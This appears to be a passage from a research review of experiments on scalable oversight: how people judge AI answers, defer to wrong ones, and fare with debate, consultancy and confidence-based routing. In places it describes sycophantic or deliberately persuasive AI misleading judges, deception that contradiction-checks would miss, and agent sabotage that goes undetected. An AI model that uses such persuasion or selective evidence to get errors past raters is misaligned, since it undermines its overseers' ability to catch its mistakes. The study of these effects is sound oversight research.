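In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10.

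In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Across all puzzles, including those where people didn't open the chat, accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people who had no chatbot.

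The 79.8% figure includes people who would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Those without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with that same answer. The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy by about 14 points, but its right answers raised it by 25. If people's behavior stayed the same, access to this chatbot would improve their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. "Surrender" fairly describes what many people did when the chatbot was wrong, but it makes the overall effect of having the chatbot sound worse than it was.

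Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

An increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. The same increase in score on a two-minute reasoning test reduced those odds by about three quarters. Reasoning ability is probably the nearest equivalent to expertise here, since nobody is an expert in these puzzles in the way that a radiologist is an expert in scans.

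A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people without a time limit. If workload caused deference, the time limit should have increased this percentage. It did reduce the number of puzzles they solved, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that money undid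 only part of the harm from a chatbot's wrong answers.

Each participant worked on one puzzle without the chatbot, and the money and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the incentives and about 19 points with them. The incentives made people try harder and solve more puzzles, so they had more right answers to abandon when the chatbot contradicted them.

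### An assistant that agrees with the novice

A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with its user, is most likely to be wrong where the user is wrong, unlike the assistants discussed so far, whose errors had nothing to do with the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two machine-learning programs. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

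Each student used one chatbot for the first program and a different one for the second. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the misconceptions in the student's question. Bo and colleagues instructed the sycophantic chatbot to validate the student's beliefs. The other chatbot had no such instruction and usually corrected those beliefs. The researchers scored the results from 0% (the original program) to 100% (every error fixed). Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly above zero.

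The students asked the two chatbots about the same number of misguided questions and relied on them about equally often, but the chatbots responded differently. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that didn't exist, received code to fix it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Seventeen of the 24 students, when asked whether the two chatbots differed, noticed no difference or mentioned something else, such as formatting. They rated both as equally helpful and reliable. Some had noticed that they did worse with one chatbot, but blamed how they had phrased their questions.

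This kind of error is especially hard for a rater to catch, because a sycophantic assistant removes the disagreement that would give them a reason to look again. If a rater tells the assistant "I think this answer is wrong" before asking for its opinion, it may repeat their first impression in more confident language. Bo and colleagues made their chatbot unusually agreeable and encouraged students to state their theories, so ordinary assistants should do less harm. The study also included no experts, who would have had fewer misconceptions for the chatbot to confirm.

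### Following good advice more than bad

The best evidence that people can tell a machine's good advice from its bad comes from a study of bowel examinations. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths found during real examinations and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. They first judged all the clips without AI. At least two weeks after judging a batch, they saw it again with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen. Laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the correct answers.

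The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% without the AI to 80.2% with it. When the AI was right, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high as without it, and when it was wrong, they were 0.54 times as high. If an endoscopist had an even chance of diagnosing a growth correctly, that chance would rise to 78% with right advice and fall to 35% with wrong advice. Blind copying would have moved the two figures equally far from 50%. Practice may explain some of the improvement because everyone used the AI in the second session, although nobody had told the endoscopists which of their first diagnoses were correct.

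The AI's diagnosis could change or disappear from one video frame to the next, and the endoscopists seem to have taken a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. This was a useful clue, since the AI was correct 90.9% of the time when they rated its confidence as very high and 66.7% when they rated it as very low. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their first one, they switched to its answer 88.8% of the time if it seemed very confident and 27.8% of the time if it seemed very unconfident.

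They still deferred, but selectively, and this made them more accurate. A rater can do the same only if the assistant's apparent confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a language model's smooth prose may not be a good guide.

The experts, who had at least five years' experience, were worse than the non-experts at telling good advice from bad. Wrong advice reduced the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis to 0.45 times their unaided level, and the non-experts' to 0.63. Right advice also helped the experts slightly less. Reverberi and colleagues attribute the first result to caution. Experts were more willing than non-experts to accept a wrong verdict of "adenoma", perhaps because missing a dangerous growth is worse than removing a harmless one. In signal detection terms, the experts may have had a lower threshold for calling something an adenoma rather than less ability to recognize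 one.

### Good advice left unused

People who resist a machine's errors may also reject its help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, or disbelieved its good answers.

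One student in the study by Bo and colleagues thought that a program was not overfitting, meaning that it had not learned its training examples too closely to work on new ones. The correcting chatbot explained that it was. The student left the program unchanged and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had disagreed.

Experts may be especially prone to this mistake. An article in Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the national security professionals fit this pattern, giving little weight to advice from any source.

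### How far expertise protects

Experts can compare the machine's answer with their own, but this seems to make much difference only when they have a lot of expertise. In the mammography experiment, the moderately experienced radiologists lost 57 points when the suggestion was wrong, almost as many as the 60 lost by the inexperienced group. Only the very experienced did much better, and they still lost 37. Confidence also offers limited protection. When the AI contradicted a diagnosis that Reverberi's endoscopists were very confident in, they switched to its answer 60% of the time, compared with 74% when their confidence was low.

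Experts did worst in experiments where researchers had planted the errors. The radiologists in the mammography study and the physicians in Pakistan received wrong advice that looked much like correct advice. Kim and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues used mistakes that real systems had made, and experienced radiologists rejected most of them, except when GPT-4 presented a list. A real system's mistake may come with a warning sign, such as a flickering diagnosis or a mark on a structure that specialists know to be harmless. Planted errors may lack such signs, so these experiments may exaggerate how often experts accept a machine's ordinary mistakes. They better show what happens when an assistant is wrong and sounds certain. Real mistakes can also mislead experts, as happened with the endoscopists in Reverberi's study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*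 (2026), a review, also describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite knowing the system was unreliable.

Expertise also matters less when an answer is hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do, and people of all kinds defer more as checking becomes harder. Developers give raters assistants because the outputs are hard to check, so even expert raters will often be judging outputs on which their expertise helps least.

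Knowing about AI doesn't replace knowing the subject. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning how language models work and how to question them, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial didn't include physicians without the course, who might have done worse.

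## Can non-experts who consult an AI beat simply accepting its answers?

Raters who reliably score higher than their assistant can't simply be copying its answers. Bowman and colleagues reported the first hopeful result of this kind for scalable oversight in 2022. They found that people who questioned a language model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone.

Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions that range from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY has questions about short stories. A QuALITY story has about 5,000 words and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and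 then 100 others alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best automated method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a reward model scored highest. People who chatted with the model did better than even this method.

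The human scores come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group whose score without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) was too high for a non-expert. Excluding them fits the purpose of the experiment, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the task to the second.

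### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People can beat a model without being able to judge its answers, as long as they can answer some questions that it gets wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement on MMLU comes from people answering the questions they know and otherwise deferring to the model.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, their unaided score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% means that k is about 0.43. If they answer those questions themselves and take the model's answer to all the others, they score

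k + (1 − k)a,

where a is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 57.2% of the time, this comes to 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always know when they know an answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. But it shows that participants could have got this score without cross-examining the model at all.

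Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80.

One would expect this if people answered easy questions themselves and asked the model about hard ones. It doesn't show that asking the model more questions made anyone less accurate, or that people who asked it many questions were deferring. A careful rater would also ask more about hard questions and still get them wrong more often than easy ones.

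On QuALITY, the average number of messages was almost the same for right answers (4.53) and wrong ones (4.54). Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have been little use there, because nobody can already know what happens in a story they haven't had time to read. The same calculation gives 72.0% for QuALITY, nearly five points below the actual score, but with four participants that gap could be chance.

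On QuALITY, participants could also check the model's answers against the story. One told Bowman and colleagues that the most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer. Participants could then search the story for the quotation to see whether the model had made it up. On MMLU, they had no such text. They could ask about each option separately, restart the conversation, and see whether the model contradicted itself, but all the information came from the model.

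Access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, where people could check the model's answers against a text, the typical difference between how confident they were and how often they were right fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, where they had no text to check, it grew from 6 points to 12.

The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over always accepting the model's answer is k(1 − a). With k at 0.43, that is 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time, but only about 4 points when it is right 90% of the time. At 90%, the rater would still catch 43% of the model's errors if they fell evenly across the questions the rater can and can't answer. But if the model correctly answers every question the rater can, the rater catches none of its errors and gets the same score as the model.

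### Consultancy and open consultancy

Experimenters can make deference less accurate by having the AI argue for wrong answers more often than it normally would. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set-up called consultancy. A consultant, either a person or an AI, argues for one of two answers, and a judge with less information asks questions and decides. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

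A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is therefore right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If r is again the share of right answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is

½r + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (r − w)/2.

Consultancy thus directly measures how well judges tell right advice from wrong, and any score reliably above 50% shows some ability. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges who questioned human consultants scored 74%, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges scored 51.25% before hearing from a consultant and 48.75% afterwards, about what they would score by always accepting the consultant's answer.

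In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the AI is. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge has to be quite discerning to do better. Open consultancy is also closer than ordinary consultancy to what a rater does when asking a chatbot about its own answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment by Bowman and colleagues as a kind of open consultancy. They also consider ordinary consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong so often.

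Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced these judges about as often when it had chosen the right answer (r) as when it had chosen the wrong one (w), so their judgments didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Human judges may do better.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested ordinary consultancy with human and AI judges. Judges answered questions about QuALITY stories they couldn't see. The consultant could see the story and quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges scored 78% (r − w = 0.56), compared with 60% (r − w = 0.20) for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The two groups answered different questions, but the improvement is large enough to suggest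 that non-experts can get real help from an AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues then made the consultants more persuasive by having one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and another pick the one most likely to convince the judge. The judge in this experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepts its answer 90% of the time must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, and can't be more than 60% accurate. A judge who always accepts is exactly 50% accurate. But consultants also gained more from the selection when arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong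 ones, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

In open consultancy, the same change could look like progress. The earlier rater, who accepted 95% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, scored 89.5% with a 90% accurate assistant. If the assistant became so persuasive that this rater accepted everything, the score would rise to 90%, even though the rater no longer caught any errors. In ordinary consultancy, the same rater's score would fall from 67.5% to 50%.

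Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The judge was too trusting in 14% and inattentive in 11%. Most of these judges had tried to evaluate the answer, but the consultant chose which parts of the story they saw. When they saw no contrary quotation, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding one or none existed. Judges who questioned the consultant themselves did only about as well as those who read a finished transcript.

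### Chatting with a model that is right three times in four

In most experiments, people with AI help don't beat an AI that is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. When the AI was better than people, people with AI help usually did worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, people with AI help usually did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether the result of Bowman and colleagues would hold where participants knew little about the subject. It covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

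The 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, each answered one two-option question from each of four subjects. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They first stated how likely they thought each option was. They then chatted with the model for as long as they liked and stated their probabilities again, typically spending about seven minutes on the whole question. The instructions included tips from the earlier experiment, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model changed its answer.

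Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted the model's original answers.

The researchers measured how far people's beliefs moved in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Beliefs moved toward the model's answer by 1.51 when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would rise to about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. People therefore had some sense of when the model was wrong, but on average they still moved toward its wrong answers.

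A person who copied the model on a random 80% of questions would also score 71%. But when the model was wrong, they would be right only about 11% of the time, assuming those questions were no harder for them than the others. Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) got it right. Participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. This gap of about 20 percentage points is twice the 10 points expected from unaided accuracy of 55%, so blind copying can't explain the result. But on the questions the model got wrong, participants still did worse than if they had tossed a coin, which would have given about 96 right answers.

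Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which participants had ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant found contradictions, worked out the answer by probing, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently gave the opposite of the answer they intended | 4 |
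| The participant consulted an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

The 20 people in the second row could have got the right answer by deferring. Without them, the difference between the two acceptance rates falls to about 0.12, hardly more than the 0.10 expected without help. The model may also have changed some right answers to wrong ones during the chat, which would make participants look less discerning than they were. The 40 people in the first row are better evidence of evaluation, but they are only about a fifth of those to whom the model gave a wrong answer.

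Many of the non-experts succeeded because the model contradicted itself, which showed that something was wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that had consistent false beliefs or was good at deceiving people.

Half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, before chatting with it. Their beliefs moved less toward the model's original answer (1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others), and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The researchers found the benefit on wrong answers in an analysis they had not planned.

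People who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. The other group was more confident in a model that was right three times in four, so its confidence usually made its probabilities more accurate. A developer who chose raters by how well their stated probabilities matched the answer key might therefore favor the ones who deferred more.

### Twenty minutes of research

Anyone would find it hard to judge an answer in seven minutes with only a chatbot to consult. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers based in Britain through Upwork, paid them at least $17.50 per question, and let them search the web. Each person answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban translation. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching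 for the original text.

Participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, before giving a final estimate. As before, they knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

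The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research, the groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer without reading the explanation.

The research did affect what people believed. Their final estimates moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But they were more confident in its wrong answers after the research than before it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people looked for and favored information that supported their existing belief that the AI was probably right.

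Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they do more research, because good evidence tends to favor the right one. Participants instead became more confident, and their notes suggest why. One person found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and concluded that it must be correct. Another couldn't understand the legal question well enough to decide and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The second person knew they were deferring, while the first seems to have believed they had tested the answer.

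Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, and these searches often wouldn't have. Recchia and colleagues had specialists review the suggested research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong. The specialists thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had labeled high priority.

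In the first wave of 67 participants, the research questions even seemed to reduce accuracy, which was 72% for people who received them and 74% for those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 participants, who could earn $15 for each right answer and could stop before the full 20 minutes were up. With so few people and several changes at once, it is impossible to tell why. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second wave, despite the bonuses.

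Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. With so few people, the group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, so the AI could have helped or hurt performance considerably. Recchia and colleagues also didn't assign people to this group at random.

Individual scores varied much more in this group, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw AI answers. The two best scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI, while the two worst scored 50.0% and 58.3%. If everyone had accepted all of GPT-4's answers, they would all have scored exactly 75%. AI help may therefore have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, narrowing the differences without raising the average. This is only a possibility, since the group had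 ten people, but an experimenter who looked only at averages would miss it.

### Which checks count as evidence?

One of the Lojban questions shows how a rater can research an answer without testing it. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in only one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. GPT-4 chose the first. One of its suggested research questions was whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Confirming this might make GPT-4 look reliable, but it doesn't help a rater choose between the options, because both begin with those words. Looking up *krixa*, which a Lojban dictionary defines as crying out or howling, could change a rater's mind.

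*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a strict standard under which a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements. An organizer who checks one requirement at random against the records has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a bad schedule, and can repeat the check until the remaining risk is small enough. Asking the model to clarify its reasoning may help the organizer decide what to check, but it doesn't count as evidence.

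Few of the checks in these experiments would meet that standard. Looking up a quotation in a QuALITY story comes close because it exposes made-up quotations, though a real one can still mislead. The chance that a web search would expose a wrong answer about surgery is unknown, and it may be close to zero for a rater who can't follow the sources.

### Older models and two-option questions

All these experiments used models several generations old. GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 in the second study date from 2023, and Bowman and colleagues' assistant is older. Current models would probably get many of the same questions right, so an experimenter would need harder questions to find errors, and non-experts would know even less about those. Newer models could also point raters to better evidence, and might have written more useful research questions. A developer therefore can't use these results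 to estimate how often today's raters would catch a model's errors.

Two-option questions also differ from much of what raters judge. A long answer or a computer program can be partly right, and a rater may be able to test one piece of it. A two-option question about surgery gives a rater less to test, and a rater who doubts the AI's answer has to accept the only alternative. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help and don't claim that more elaborate ones would fail. But they knew of no published experiment in which any method had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model.

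## Which kinds of AI help lead raters to check?

Human raters can still help when the assistant is more accurate overall, as long as they are more accurate on some items and the developer can find those items. Jain and colleagues tried this with their fact-checking assistant. Across 1,918 sentences written by chatbots, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six raters on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

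The researchers then kept the assistant's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62%. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of the raters, who never saw the assistant's verdict and so couldn't defer to it. The raters were right on about 200 of those 280, and the assistant on about 169. Using the raters' verdicts there raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, higher than either people or the assistant alone.

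This method, called confidence-based routing, works only if the AI's confidence is low on the items it tends to get wrong, and if people don't get the same items wrong. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to report the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found much less to gain on a wider mix of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, and the human raters' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

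The AI's confidence was least useful on three tests of detecting deception, where it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On one of them, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time and still confident. A developer who routed cases by confidence would leave those errors with the AI. The researchers suggest that the type of problem might be a better guide. In one set of 100 conversations, people noticed when a chatbot was steering a researcher toward revealing an email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links disguised as educational resources. This difference is worth following up, but the sample is too small to base a routing rule on.

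### Nine ways of showing the same work

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 low-confidence sentences. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so a rater who copied it would do worse than one who ignored it. The assistant's output comes in separate parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others. One group of raters saw its web searches and their results, and another also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence. Six more groups saw different combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence figures. The ninth saw two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it wasn't. A tenth group worked without the assistant.

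Only the search results with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, from 67.3% for raters working alone to 73.3%. (A caption in the paper gives the first figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other figures.) The table compares this display with a fuller one that added the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. The last column, r − w, is the rate at which raters agreed with right verdicts minus the rate at which they agreed with wrong ones.

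| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | r − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.33 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.43 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.31 |

(The 45% follows from the other two accuracy figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the assistant was right and far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They agreed with more of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 0.95, compared with 0.85 for unaided raters, but their bias toward accepting was also stronger, at −0.60 compared with −0.14. The quotations raised sensitivity to about 1.18 and moved the bias only to −0.23. By this measure, the quotations mostly improved raters' judgment, while the full display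 mostly made raters more likely to agree with the assistant.

Raters who saw only quotations had no verdict to copy, but they could still have deferred to the assistant's choice of quotations, as judges do when a one-sided adviser decides which parts of a story they see. That choice can't have misled them very often, because they did at least as well as unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Some of those wrong verdicts may have come with sound quotations, as in the blueberry example.

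A verdict shown with a confidence figure, but no evidence or reasoning, also made raters significantly worse when the assistant was wrong, while a verdict shown alone did not. This contrast is weak evidence, because one of the displays that did not make raters significantly worse had almost the same estimated effect as the verdict with a confidence figure.

Raters who saw only search results did no better than those without help. They took longer per sentence than any other group, so they may have read a great deal and found little they could use. If so, the assistant helped by picking out the two or three sentences that mattered.

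Showing raters two opposing arguments didn't help either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of raters working alone. Raters no longer adopted the assistant's mistakes, but they also gained nothing when it was right. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so a better version might help.

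A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily choose the wrong display. If raters behaved on every sentence as they did on these 280, they would be more accurate with the display of reasoning and verdicts than with the quotations whenever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. With an assistant that is right 87.7% of the time, they would score about 81% with the reasoning and verdicts and 77% with the quotations. Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays overtook the quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But no display made raters more accurate than the assistant over the whole set, so a developer who wanted higher accuracy could have gained more by using the assistant's verdicts directly.

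### Practice and pay

The AI assistance that helped beginners stopped helping as the raters gained experience. In the last wave of experiments, raters working alone were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% earlier. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the reasoning, verdicts and confidence figures scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those working alone. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts without the confidence figures did not differ significantly in accuracy from those working alone.

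Practiced raters, like the better-motivated participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment, had more correct answers that they could abandon when an assistant contradicted them. This may be why the fullest display hurt their performance.

Practice may also have contributed to the study's best result. When Jain and colleagues routed the low-confidence sentences to raters who could see the quotations, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters. But the figure for unaided raters came from the first wave, while many of the raters who saw the quotations had practiced since then, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped. In the last wave, which ran both conditions at the same time, accuracy with routing was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% with unaided raters. It was 88.9% when raters saw the fullest display.

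The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. It had no significant effect on overall accuracy, with or without help. Unaided raters seemed to try harder on difficult sentences, since their accuracy on those the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant. But raters with a bonus who saw the reasoning and verdicts still followed the assistant when it was wrong. A bonus may make raters try harder, but if they are shown a persuasive wrong explanation, some of that effort probably goes into reading it.

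### Two candidate answers, or smaller questions

An assistant can also express uncertainty by offering more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini gave raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% without the suggestions to 38.3% with them, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The accuracy of the raters' majority vote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

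About two thirds of the individual improvement came from the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant. The researchers call this over-reliance, which seems too strong if the word means doing worse with help than without it, because raters did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong. But they had not become much better at catching its errors, and their final score was almost exactly what they would have got by always taking its first choice.

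Other details fit deference better than evaluation. Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by letting raters test one specific claim instead of searching through a long text. On tedious questions, raters used suggestions as a shortcut.

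The "unaided" raters in this study could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. Some may therefore have had help from a different assistant, which would make the measured benefit of the suggestions harder to interpret.

The same study tested splitting each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini broke a question into about nine parts on average, answered them, and asked the rater for help when it was less than 80% confident in an answer. It then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose on questions that divide naturally, such as those about long stories, but overall accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below that of unaided raters.

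On the deception tests, the method got all 17 questions wrong. The AI had divided the conversation's subject matter into parts and left out the question of whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. A rater might, for instance, have carefully checked gardening advice in a conversation where the chatbot was trying to deceive someone, and those checks would have had no bearing on the verdict. If the overseen model or a copy of it chooses the parts, a rater can evaluate every part and still defer on the question they are supposed to judge.

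### Written reasons when there is no answer key

Much of what raters judge, such as whether an essay is good or a plan is promising, has no agreed right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied AI help with such judgments at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. The screeners were 156 students and 72 staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts. Everyone had to pass or fail each entry while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

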